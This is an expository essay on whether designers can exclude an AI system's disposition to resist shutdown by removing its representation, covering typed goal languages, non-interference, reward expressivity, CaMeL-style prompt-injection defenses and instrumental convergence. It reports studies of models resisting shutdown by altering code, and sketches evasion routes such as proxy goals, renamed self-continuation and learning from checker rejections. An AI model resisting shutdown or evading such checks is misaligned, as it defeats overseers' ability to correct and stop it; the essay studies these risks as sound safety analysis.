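# Excluding goals by architecture: does removing a representation guarantee that an AI system lacks a disposition?

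## Goals, representations and dispositions

Exclusion by architecture is a proposal in AI safety to build systems that cannot state, value or conceive of a dangerous goal, in the hope that behaviour serving the goal will then never occur. The usual example is the system's own survival. Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot want it never to resist when a worker switches it off. They can reward it for stopping on command and penalise it for carrying on, until it stops reliably. Or they can build it with no means of forming the goal of its own survival or giving that goal any weight.

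Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot close to this one. A large language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a shutdown button. When the model detected a person pressing the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour rarer but did not end it in simulation.

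### Architecture, representation and goal

A system's architecture is the fixed structure its designers write down, as opposed to what the system learns from data. For the warehouse robot, it includes the program that links the cameras to the route planner and the list of commands the planner accepts. It does not include the numerical weights that training adjusts.

A representation is a part or state of a system that stands for something and that the system can use in its computation. Researchers also use the word in looser and stricter senses, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. A stricter sense requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could use. The strictest requires that the system actually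 use the state, so that it affects what happens downstream. The signal leaving the retina, for example, contains information about which object is in view, but further processing has to unpack it. Similarly, the warehouse robot's designers may delete every variable that stands for "I am running" and still leave the battery voltage, the wheel speed and the time since the last command, which together carry much the same information. A later stage that learns from data could reconstruct that information.

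*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes a representation for a person from a representation by function. The bent metal strip in a thermostat represents temperature by function because somebody put it there to measure temperature. The word "survival" in a robot's source code is a representation for the programmers, and deleting it does not remove the disposition if some other state still performs the function that the word described.

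A system values a terminal goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. An observer can easily mistake one for the other. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant cannot tell from the choice whether she likes vegetables or merely wants to be healthy. The paper then uses a toy environment with three states to show how badly an agent can do when it confuses the two kinds of goal. To collect a large reward M, the agent has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after collecting M it spends a long time in a neutral state. Suppose the agent has learned a slightly wrong reward function that gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20. If M is large and the wait in the neutral state is long enough,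 an agent that maximises its average learned reward stays in the intermediate state permanently. Its average true reward is then −1, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error when people choose with the future in mind and the method assumes that they do not. In the warehouse, staff prefer a running robot to a stopped one because running robots move pallets. By the same mechanism, a reward function learned from their choices could score running as good in itself, although nobody wrote survival into the objective. Even a robot without this error has an instrumental reason to stay on, since it can't move pallets when it is off.

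### Dispositions, their bases and their masks

A disposition is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) pairs each disposition with a stimulus condition and a manifestation, which for fragility are roughly striking and breaking. The simplest analysis is a conditional: an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

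Resistance to shutdown fits this pattern, though it has many stimuli and many manifestations. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a working definition. The stimulus occurs when a model learns that it will be shut down, deleted, replaced, paused or retired, or when somebody asks how it feels about the prospect. The manifestations include pleading, delaying, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt, recruiting the user as an advocate and seeking backup copies. A model that acknowledges the decision and helps with the handover does not count as resisting. Putting the off switch out of a robot's reach prevents only one of many manifestations.

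The definition deliberately leaves out any inner wish to survive, because a robot that reliably avoids being switched off poses the same safety problem whether or not it wants to stay on. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), dispositionalists take a desire to be a suitable set of dispositions, while representationalists require more of the internal structure of whatever has the desire. If the dispositionalists are right, the robot wants to stay on, whatever its designers left out of it. It may have no such desire if the representationalists are right, even though it behaves the same way.

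A glass is fragile because of some feature of its microscopic structure. Philosophers call this feature the causal basis of the disposition, meaning the property that, together with a stimulus such as a blow, is enough to bring about the manifestation (here, breaking). One disposition can have several bases. Some fragile things break because of an irregular atomic structure and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. The philosophers Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson concluded in 1982 that fragility cannot be identical with any one of these structures, and Prior and Jackson went on to treat it as the property of having some structure or other that plays this causal role. David Armstrong held instead that a disposition is identical with its basis, but he too allowed that a different property might have played the same role. On either view, removing one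 basis removes the disposition only if nothing else in the system can bring about the same manifestation.

The warehouse robot might resist shutdown because its objective rewards running time, because it learned to imitate people who fear death, or because it still has pallets to move. Evidence from a real model suggests that the last reason deserves attention. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* analysed the reasoning of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test environment introduced by Palisade Research, and traced its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance vanished. This was a brief investigation of one environment, and it does not show that every model resists for this reason. But it illustrates how a designer could remove a system's wish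 to survive without changing its resistance to shutdown.

A disposition can also be present and never show. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from striking to breaking, without changing the glass. A fink, as philosophers call it, changes the object itself at the critical moment. A reverse-cycle fink on a live wire, for instance, makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. With a mimic, something outside the object produces the manifestation although the object has no such disposition. A robot that keeps rolling because the wireless network lost the stop command only looks as if it is resisting.

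Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the packed glass. They hold that it no longer has the disposition to break when struck, only a disposition to break when struck without packing. For the glass, this dispute is mostly about wording, since everyone agrees on what happens once the packing comes off. It is harder to settle when the mask is part of the object. Training changes the same weights that hold everything else a network has learned, so whatever blocks the resistance is inside the system. Choi argues that an object is not fragile if it has a built-in property that would always prevent it from breaking. Several philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell, have criticised this view. If Choi is right, successful training can remove a disposition in the full sense. But his argument requires the safeguard to be as permanent as the rest of the object,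 and further training or an unusual prompt may remove it from a network.

Dispositions can also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. This account fits the robot dog, with its 52 trials in 100. By the same account, the warehouse designers are asking for a lot, because "never" means a proportion of zero across all cases, including those nobody has thought of.

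### Where designers can exclude a goal

Designers can try to exclude a goal in four places: the language in which goals are written, the values in the objective, the world model, and the internal states of a trained network.

Suppose the warehouse robot accepts goals only in a formal language with terms for pallets, shelves and routes. Nobody can then give it the goal "keep yourself running", because the language cannot express it. But a permitted goal, such as keeping a loading bay clear at all hours, can still require the robot to stay on.

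Survival can also be left out of the objective, the function that scores outcomes. The robot may still represent its own survival, but survival adds nothing to the score in itself. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, states the condition exactly as U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′), where s and s′ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the system is operating, U is the system's utility (the number by which it ranks states) and G measures how far its terminal goal has been achieved. Being switched on therefore counts only for what it adds to the goal.

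A more drastic exclusion removes something from the world model, the representation of the world that the system uses to predict and plan. A robot whose world model does not represent the robot itself cannot predict its own shutdown, so it cannot account for it in its plans.

In the other three places, designers know what they left out because they wrote the structure themselves. But the representations inside a neural network form during training, so researchers have to find one before they can erase it.

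### Proof, test and intention

A claim that a system lacks a disposition may rest on a proof from the system's structure, on tests, or only on what the designers intended.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will resist shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. He makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. It follows that an agent which prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press. The conclusion no longer follows if one denies any of the assumptions, and Thorstad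 points out that some natural replies deny the one about interference. A proof that the warehouse robot never resists would depend on its premises in the same way. The robot would also need to have the structure that the proof describes, which cannot be taken for granted. Mao concedes that language models trained on human feedback have no explicit utility function for the formula above to govern.

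Tests examine the real system, but only under chosen conditions. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction. Thorstad objects that this was one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. These are fair objections to sweeping conclusions about future systems, but they apply more strongly to a claim of absence, because a single trial can show that resistance occurs, while no number of trials without resistance can show that it never will. Results also depend on the choice of test items. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether suppressing a model's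 knowledge of chemistry removed it or masked it. The result was 53 percent of what pure masking would give on the items used to select the settings, but only 7 percent on new items. Good behaviour also has more than one possible explanation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several for the same compliant answer, including a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit triggered by signs of an evaluation, and strategic deception.

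A designer's intention is the weakest ground for claiming that a system lacks a disposition, but it can be mistaken for proof. Mao writes that in an existentially indifferent system the motive for resisting shutdown is "absent by construction". Later in the same paper, he describes a planning constraint meant to keep that motive from coming back, and grants that he has specified a requirement without proving that any system would meet it.

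The value of exclusion by architecture depends on how much performance the restriction sacrifices, whether the system can work around it, and whether anyone can verify that the disposition is absent. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the performance that a system gives up in exchange for safety. For example, a robot that cannot represent its own shutdown cannot warn the night shift that it will be offline at two o'clock. Mao admits that a capable system might evade the prohibition by reintroducing self-continuation under another description, such as "task continuity" or "resource availability". He also admits that nobody can tell from outputs alone whether a system has no preference for its own survival or has learned not to show one.

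## Restricting the language in which goals are written

A typed goal space is a formal language of permitted goals in which goals about forbidden kinds of thing are ill-formed. A checker examines each proposed goal, and the system receives only the goals that pass. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, use the same method. If a programmer tries to multiply a date by a street address, a strict compiler reports a type error and the program never starts. The compiler can detect the error without running the program or knowing its inputs.

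Restricting the goal language has an advantage over penalizing the forbidden goal. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot score resistance to shutdown at minus one million. A plan that resists shutdown and earns two million elsewhere still has a positive total score. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025), an essay that treats alignment as a typing problem, traces this weakness to standard decision theory's assumption that every possible future has a value. The essay proposes leaving some futures without a value, so that no reward can outweigh them. An ill-typed goal also has no score, so the robot cannot trade it against anything.

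The check also covers infinitely many goals, including those nobody has thought of, which no finite set of tests can do. And the checker can be short enough for a person to read in full, however capable the system becomes.

### A goal language for the warehouse robot

Suppose the designers write the following grammar, in which a vertical bar means "or":

```
Part  ::= pallet1 | pallet2 | ... | pallet900 | lever12
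Place ::= bay1 | bay2 | ... | bay20 | on12 | off12
Time  ::= 00:00 | 00:01 | ... | 23:59 | t
Goal  ::= at(Part, Place, Time)
        | not Goal
        | (Goal and Goal)
        | (Goal or Goal)
        | for every t, Goal
```

The parts are the pallets and one lever, which belongs to circuit breaker 12 on the warehouse's electrical panel. The lever's two positions, on12 and off12, count as places. The variable t stands for any time of day. A manager who wants pallet 7, but not pallet 9, in bay 3 at 14:00 writes (at(pallet7, bay3, 14:00) and not at(pallet9, bay3, 14:00)). The checker rejects at(bay3, pallet7, 14:00) because bay3 is a place and the grammar requires a part in that position. It also rejects at(robot, bay3, 22:00) because "robot" is not on any of the lists.

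No well-formed goal mentions the robot, and the proof is by induction on the form of the goal. The shortest goals have the form at(p, l, t), where p comes from the list of parts, l from the list of places and t from the list of times. None of these lists contains a term for the robot, so no goal of this form does. If two goals A and B contain no such term, then neither do "not A", "(A and B)", "(A or B)" and "for every t, A", because these add only connectives, brackets and a time variable. Every goal in the language is built from the shortest goals in a finite number of such steps, so none mentions the robot.

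The proof covers only the statements that the goal language allows. It does not show what the robot will do when it pursues one of these goals, because it includes neither the robot's planner nor the warehouse. It also does not constrain any part of the robot that learns from data, since such a part need not use the goal language. Even the result about statements depends on what the names refer to. If a clerk enters the robot in the stock list as pallet901 and somebody updates the grammar to match, the checker accepts the new name like any other pallet, and the language can then state goals about the robot.

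*Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* similarly admits that its central theorem is a tautology. The theorem is that an agent that can evaluate only those changes to itself that preserve a certain core, which the essay calls the "Sovereign Kernel", will never choose a change that destroys the core. The essay says that all the difficulty lies in the definitions and in enforcing them.

The definitions matter a great deal for shutdown. One condition on the kernel is that future versions must be the same agent and not a replacement, so the typing rule stops the agent from choosing to rewrite itself into something else. The essay presents this as protection against self-corruption and acknowledges that a stable agent may still pursue dangerous goals. But the rule works against designers who want a robot that accepts being superseded, because it builds in something close to self-preservation, which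 types can just as easily exclude.

### A permitted goal that protects the robot

Breaker 12 supplies rack 12, a cabinet of computers that runs the stock database. The manager wants rack 12 to stay powered, which in the goal language becomes:

for every t, at(lever12, on12, t)

The goal is well-typed and has an ordinary business reason. But the robot's controller also runs on rack 12, so in this building the robot is on exactly when rack 12 has power, and the goal amounts to "keep the robot running". An electrician who cuts the robot's power at the panel would defeat the goal, so a capable planner has a reason to stop her. The lever is a proxy for the robot, meaning a permitted variable that carries the same information as an excluded one.

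The designers could delete lever12 from the language. They would then have to consider the door of the electrical room, the fuel can for the backup generator and the fan that cools the rack, since each is also a part with a place. They also could no longer ask for something the warehouse needs.

A more thorough repair is to give the checker the wiring diagram and have it reject every goal that the robot can achieve only while it is running. This excludes the lever goal, but it also excludes "pallet 7 in bay 3 at two o'clock" if only the robot can move pallet 7, and so rules out most of the robot's work. Designers could look for an intermediate rule that allows running as a means to a delivery but not as a hidden purpose. To apply it, the checker would need a model of the warehouse and a way to judge purposes, so it would no longer be short, and its results would change whenever somebody rewired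 the building. The induction would not help either, because it relied only on the form of goals.

Deleting the lever also leaves untouched the case in which no proxy is present and an ordinary delivery goal makes staying on useful.

### Non-interference

Computer security faced a version of this problem decades ago. Early security models consisted of rules about which users could read or write which files. Rushby (1992) notes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that it is easy to build systems that satisfy the letter of such rules but are obviously insecure. Similarly, a system can comply with a ban on words in its goal language and still have the disposition the ban was meant to exclude.

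The alternative is to state what must have no effect on what. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this non-interference. Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let wᵤ be the output that user u sees after the system has processed w. Let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from a group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with u if and only if

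wᵤ = P(w)ᵤ for every sequence w.

In their example, G's commands create, change or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with u, then whatever u reads from the file is the same with or without them. If the file did not exist at the start, u will always find that it does not exist.

For the warehouse robot, G could be every source of news about its shutdown, such as the maintenance calendar and the manager's messages about replacing it, and the output is the robot's movements. Non-interference requires the robot to move in exactly the same way when all that news is deleted from its input. This is stronger than a ban on words because it doesn't depend on what variables are called. The robot fails if news of its shutdown changes any movement, even if that news is stored in a variable with an innocent label, such as Mao's "resource availability".

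Non-interference can also be proved, and this proof is about what the machine does. Rushby gives a version of the unwinding theorem, which reduces a claim about all possible input sequences to three conditions on single steps. For each observer, the analyst groups together the machine's internal states that look alike to that observer. First, states that look alike must give the observer the same output. Second, the same action, taken in two states that look alike, must lead to states that still look alike. Third, an action from a forbidden source must leave the state looking as it did before. If all three hold, induction on the length of the input sequence shows that the forbidden source never affects what the observer sees. The analyst needs a precise model of the machine's states and steps. Designers can supply one for a planner they wrote by hand, but the states of a trained network don't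 come grouped in this way.

Even a successful proof leaves some routes open. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address inferring unauthorised information from authorised information. If the designers forbid the calendar and the messages as sources but allow the robot its cameras, the robot can still see an electrician walking towards the panel with a toolbag. The designers therefore have to identify every source of the same information, so the difficulty with proxies recurs when they label the inputs.

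A fixed habit can also prevent a shutdown and still pass the test. For example, a robot that parks against the door of the electrical room every night, whatever anyone has planned, passes because its movements do not depend on news of a shutdown.

But non-interference can be too strong to be useful. A login program has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so it must reveal something about the stored one. Similarly, the stop button has to affect the robot's movements, or pressing it would do nothing.

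Rushby's report deals with channel control, his term for policies that allow influence only along certain routes. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. The body of each message may reach the network side only through the encryption unit, the address, which the network has to read, goes through a separate bypass, and no other route may exist. In the robot, the corresponding design would send the stop signal to the wheels through a brake and never through the planner, so the planner would have no advance notice to plan around. Rushby treats the correct behavior of components on the permitted route as a separate problem, so somebody would still have to show that the brake works. The planner could also detect the stop through the wheel sensors, unless the designers close that route as well.

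### What goal languages cannot state

Any restriction on a goal language also excludes some useful goals. Researchers have studied this loss most closely in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is its goal language. Most reward functions in use are Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on that step.

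Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such functions cannot express every task. One of their counterexamples can be adapted to the warehouse. Suppose the robot passes two crossings on its round and must turn left at exactly one of them, no matter which. The acceptable behaviours are left-right and right-left. Suppose some Markov reward makes both optimal. Because left-right is optimal, left is a best action at the first crossing and right at the second. Because right-left is also optimal, right is a best action at the first crossing and left at the second. Both turns are then equally good at both crossings, so left-left and right-right are optimal too, although the task forbids them. This happens because the reward at the second crossing cannot depend on what the robot did at the first.

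Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks in small artificial environments for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also found an efficient algorithm that, given a task in a known, finite environment, decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs it if it does. Their results assume that all acceptable behaviours must be exactly optimal. If it is enough for them to be nearly optimal and better than every unacceptable one, Markov rewards can express more tasks, though still not all.

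Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, identified classes of tasks that a Markov reward mostly cannot express, and several of them look like safety requirements. One is strict priority, which here means avoiding collisions first and using the number of pallets moved only to choose between plans that avoid them equally well. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Whatever weight the sum gives to collisions, a large enough gain in pallets outweighs a small enough increase in risk. The theorem thus extends the objection to penalties from the start of this section to the whole language of Markov rewards. It also rules out, except in degenerate cases, the instruction to move as many pallets as possible while keeping safety above a fixed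 threshold.

Caution is also hard to state. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference by applying a curve of diminishing returns to the total reward. Skalse and Abate showed that no new Markov reward reproduces such a curve across all possible courses of events, at least when the discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose weight) is 0.5 or higher, as it almost always is in practice. The only changes to the total that a new reward can reproduce are rescaling it and shifting it by a constant.

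The third class concerns what the system could do, rather than what it does. The paper's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. "Never enter a state in which nobody can stop you" has the same form. For any one environment that they fully understand, designers can write a Markov reward that ranks behaviours correctly, but they have to work out by hand which states allow a return. No single reward ranks behaviours correctly in every environment, unless the instruction does not depend on what is possible. A robot that will work in buildings its designers have never seen needs this kind of instruction.

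These results all concern rankings of behaviours. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task specifies only one desired behaviour, and that behaviour is a fixed rule from states to actions, some Markov reward makes it optimal. They prefer the stricter standard of ranking behaviours because training seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect behaviours correctly. But the weaker result matters for exclusion. Parking against the door of the electrical room is a fixed rule from states to actions, so some Markov reward makes it optimal. One point for every minute of running time is also a Markov reward. A goal language can therefore be too weak to express "safety first" but still able to express a goal of survival.

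Changing the language changes which goals can be written, but limits remain. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They counted one as at least as expressive as another only if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of behaviours that the other can. Reward machines, for example, add a small memory to the reward function, which would solve the problem of the two crossings. Linear temporal logic describes whole courses of events with words such as "always" and "eventually". Each can express a ranking that the other cannot. A formula of temporal logic is either true or false of a course of events, so in a fully predictable environment it cannot rank three fixed behaviours in strict order. Subramani and colleagues concluded that none of the 17 is both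 dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below temporal logic because reward machines cannot express requirements on an infinite sequence, such as returning to the charging dock again and again for ever. Its conclusion differs from that of Subramani and colleagues because it compares the sequences of events that a language can describe, while they compare rankings of behaviours.

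### Safety goals that mention the system

The warehouse grammar has no term for the robot, so its designers cannot use it to write some of the goals they most want. "Stop when told" requires the robot to be still after somebody presses the button. "Report your own errors" requires the robot to distinguish pallets it put in the wrong bay from those a forklift driver put there.

Sometimes a paraphrase helps. If the language has a term for the button, "After the button is pressed, no pallet changes place" comes close to "stop". But a robot can obey it while still driving around the building, and a worker who moves a pallet by hand makes it false. For errors, the nearest equivalent is a log of every misplaced pallet, which doesn't separate the robot's mistakes from everyone else's and misses other kinds of error, such as a corrupted map. These paraphrases rely on the same correlations that made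 the lever dangerous, so designers who remove the correlated terms lose the paraphrases too.

A better option is to readmit the robot under tight rules. Suppose the designers add the basic goals pressed(button, t) and stopped(robot, t), and forbid "not" in front of any goal that contains "stopped". They can now write "stop when told" as

for every t, (not pressed(button, t) or stopped(robot, t+1))

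where t+1 is the following minute. Nobody can write "for every t, not stopped(robot, t)", which would be the survival goal in plain terms. A second induction proves something stronger than the absence of a word. Take any goal of the new language that is true, change "stopped" from false to true at some moment, and leave every other fact as it was. The goal is still true. For a basic goal this is obvious, "and", "or" and "for every" preserve it, and "not" never applies to anything that contains "stopped". So no goal in the language counts a stop as bad in itself, much as Mao's condition of indifference requires.

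In a real warehouse, the other facts do not stay as they were, because a stopped robot delivers no pallets. The goal itself is also flawed. It is true whenever nobody presses the button, so a robot can fulfil it by blocking the way to the button. To prevent this, the designers need to add a requirement that somebody can always press the button. That requirement is about what is possible, which a Markov reward cannot capture across environments. Some logics can express it. Computation tree logic, for instance, has symbols for "on every possible path" and "on some possible path", so it can require that from every state, some path leads to a press of the button. Each repair makes the language more useful for safety, but also takes it further from a simple grammar that a person could check at a glance.

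### CaMeL and its successors

Information-flow rules already restrict some AI agents built on language models. These agents read emails and web pages and call tools, such as a program that sends messages. Their best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to prevent this by construction.

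*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. CaMeL divides the agent between two language models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material, but has no access to tools and can only return a piece of data, such as a name or an address. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call.

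In one of the paper's examples, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting at three. If an attacker posts a message ordering the agent to delete its user's files, the architecture keeps that order from reaching the model that writes plans, because the quarantined model can return only an email address. If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it. The architecture doesn't prevent this, so the note will go to the attacker unless somebody has written a policy that forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

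In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the untrusted messages do not interfere with the text of the plan, because the privileged model would write the same plan if they were deleted. They affect the data only through a guarded route, much like those in Rushby's encryption device. CaMeL therefore excludes goals by their source, rather than by their subject as the warehouse grammar does. This guarantee does not cover a planner with an aim of its own. The policies might still block some of its tool calls, as Nikolaou and colleagues note of corrupted plans, but it could carry out any plan that the policies permit.

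The evidence on lost performance is encouraging but limited. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents various tasks while exposing them to planted instructions. It describes CaMeL's performance on the tasks themselves as "comparable" but does not quantify the difference.

Later designs try to reduce the remaining drawbacks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. It can also hide selected information from the planning model. They report that this widens the range of AgentDojo tasks that an agent can complete securely. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds an agent called Prudentia on the FIDES code and considers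 a different drawback, how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. With information-flow control, the agent asks only when a tool call fails a policy check. The paper reports that agents with this control complete the same share of tasks with more autonomy.

CaMeLoT comes closest to the compiler that opened this section. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, while the plan is already running. These policies cannot naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve every security incident or pass it to a response team before finishing. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of all the steps it might take and states each rule in computation tree logic. A standard verification program then checks the rule on every path through the diagram before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks the rule,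 the planner receives a description of that path and tries again until a plan passes or it runs out of attempts. The diagram lets loops repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT blocks some safe plans, but a loop that runs longer than expected cannot cause it to miss a violation.

CaMeLoT checks plans, whereas the warehouse checker checks only goals. In the rack example, the goal of keeping the lever on looks harmless, but the plan may include pushing the lever back up after the electrician has pulled it down, and a rule can forbid that step whatever its purpose. However, the rule can refer only to steps that appear in the plan. A robot that protects the panel by parking in front of it needs only the command to drive. The feedback saves work when the planner has made a mistake, but a planner trying to get a forbidden result past the checker could learn from each rejection what to avoid.

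CaMeLoT can also take its rules from ordinary language. A language model turns the user's request into requirements, and a fixed procedure rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that do not exist. The procedure cannot check whether a well-formed rule matches what the user meant. Goguen and Meseguer faced the same limit in 1982, when they divided securing a system into four stages: finding out what a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

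## Giving the system's own survival no value

Designers can also leave the goal language unrestricted and rely on an objective that gives no value to the system's own continued operation as such.

### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun explain why they expect machines to have no survival instinct. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection built those aims into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence itself is only the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal, and having it does not give a system any particular goal. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argue, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

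An essay published by Human Progress extends the argument by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, since designers decide which systems to keep and select for obedience. It concedes that this would change if AI systems competed and reproduced without supervision, so it favours banning self-replicating AI. As evidence that having goals does not create a survival drive, it points out that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate.

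The chess engine is weak evidence. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley discusses a similar program, DeepMind's MuZero, which he thinks doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. We therefore can't infer from its compliance what it would do if it had both that knowledge and a way to stop them.

Evolution can also influence a machine indirectly, because language models learn from text written by people, whom natural selection did shape. Mao thinks that the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments most likely comes from this text. He considers this good news, because different training data could then remove the behaviour. But it also means that designers can leave survival out of the objective they write and still get a system that has learned to value it. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not require a survival instinct, but their argument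 does not establish that a particular trained system lacks one.

### Existential indifference

Mao's name for the property he wants is existential indifference. His condition, which the opening section quoted, is

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

for every pair of states s and s′ that differ only in whether the system is operating. Since U is the system's utility and G its progress on the terminal goal, the left side is how much more the system values the state in which it is on, and the right side is how much better its goal is doing in that state.

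Suppose that in state s the robot is on and 40 pallets are in place, and that state s′ is the same except that the robot is off. The robot's goal concerns only pallets, so G(s) = G(s′), and the condition requires U(s) = U(s′). If its utility were instead G + w when it is on and G when it is off, U(s) would exceed U(s′) by w, so existential indifference requires w to be zero.

A system can satisfy this condition and still value nothing except running. If its terminal goal is "run for as many minutes as possible", then U and G can be the same function, and the equation holds for every pair of states. Designers therefore also have to keep survival out of G, which Mao assumes elsewhere in the paper.

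A further clause covers cases where the system cannot work out how its shutdown would affect the goal. It must then judge its own continuation by the same standards of evidence as anything else, with no prior bias towards staying on. It may still conclude from the evidence that it does the job better than the available replacement, and act on that conclusion. Mao gives the example of a system that has run an archive for five years with the goal of preserving and expanding human knowledge. If it is indifferent to its own survival, it tells people where another system would do better and supports a more capable successor. But Mao writes that it may resist if the case for shutting it down is poor, because its continued operation serves the goal better.

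### Survival as a means

That last possibility is the standard objection to this approach. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example is a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no more games, so by its own values any action that lets people turn it off has very low utility (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point in a line that Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that wants to deliver coffee and understands that it can't do so when it is off has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

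This answers the argument from evolution, because the reasoning applies to anything that pursues a goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends it to companies and committees, which nobody thinks inherited an instinct. He allows exceptions for odd goals, such as turning oneself off. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may destroy itself to leave the other in control.

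The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that certain instrumental goals, including survival, are useful for a very wide range of terminal goals. Tarsney (2025) formalises this claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers an agent whose terminal goals are unknown and represents this ignorance by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. At each choice, the agent considers the probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about. If the agent is destroyed, the only distribution left is the one that results from its absence. A surviving agent could usually obtain that same distribution by doing nothing, and it can also choose from others.

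Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose a larger set of options than a smaller set contained in it. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger, so that survival widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent chooses survival with probability 1. This is because a surviving agent can always choose a distribution close to the best one in the smaller set that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to survive.

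He also doubts that the result predicts much. Real choices almost always involve trade-offs, so one set of options seldom contains another. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, and he expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The warehouse also involves a trade-off. If the manager replaces the robot with a stronger model, the robot can't get the same result by staying on and doing nothing, because it can't lift what the stronger model lifts.

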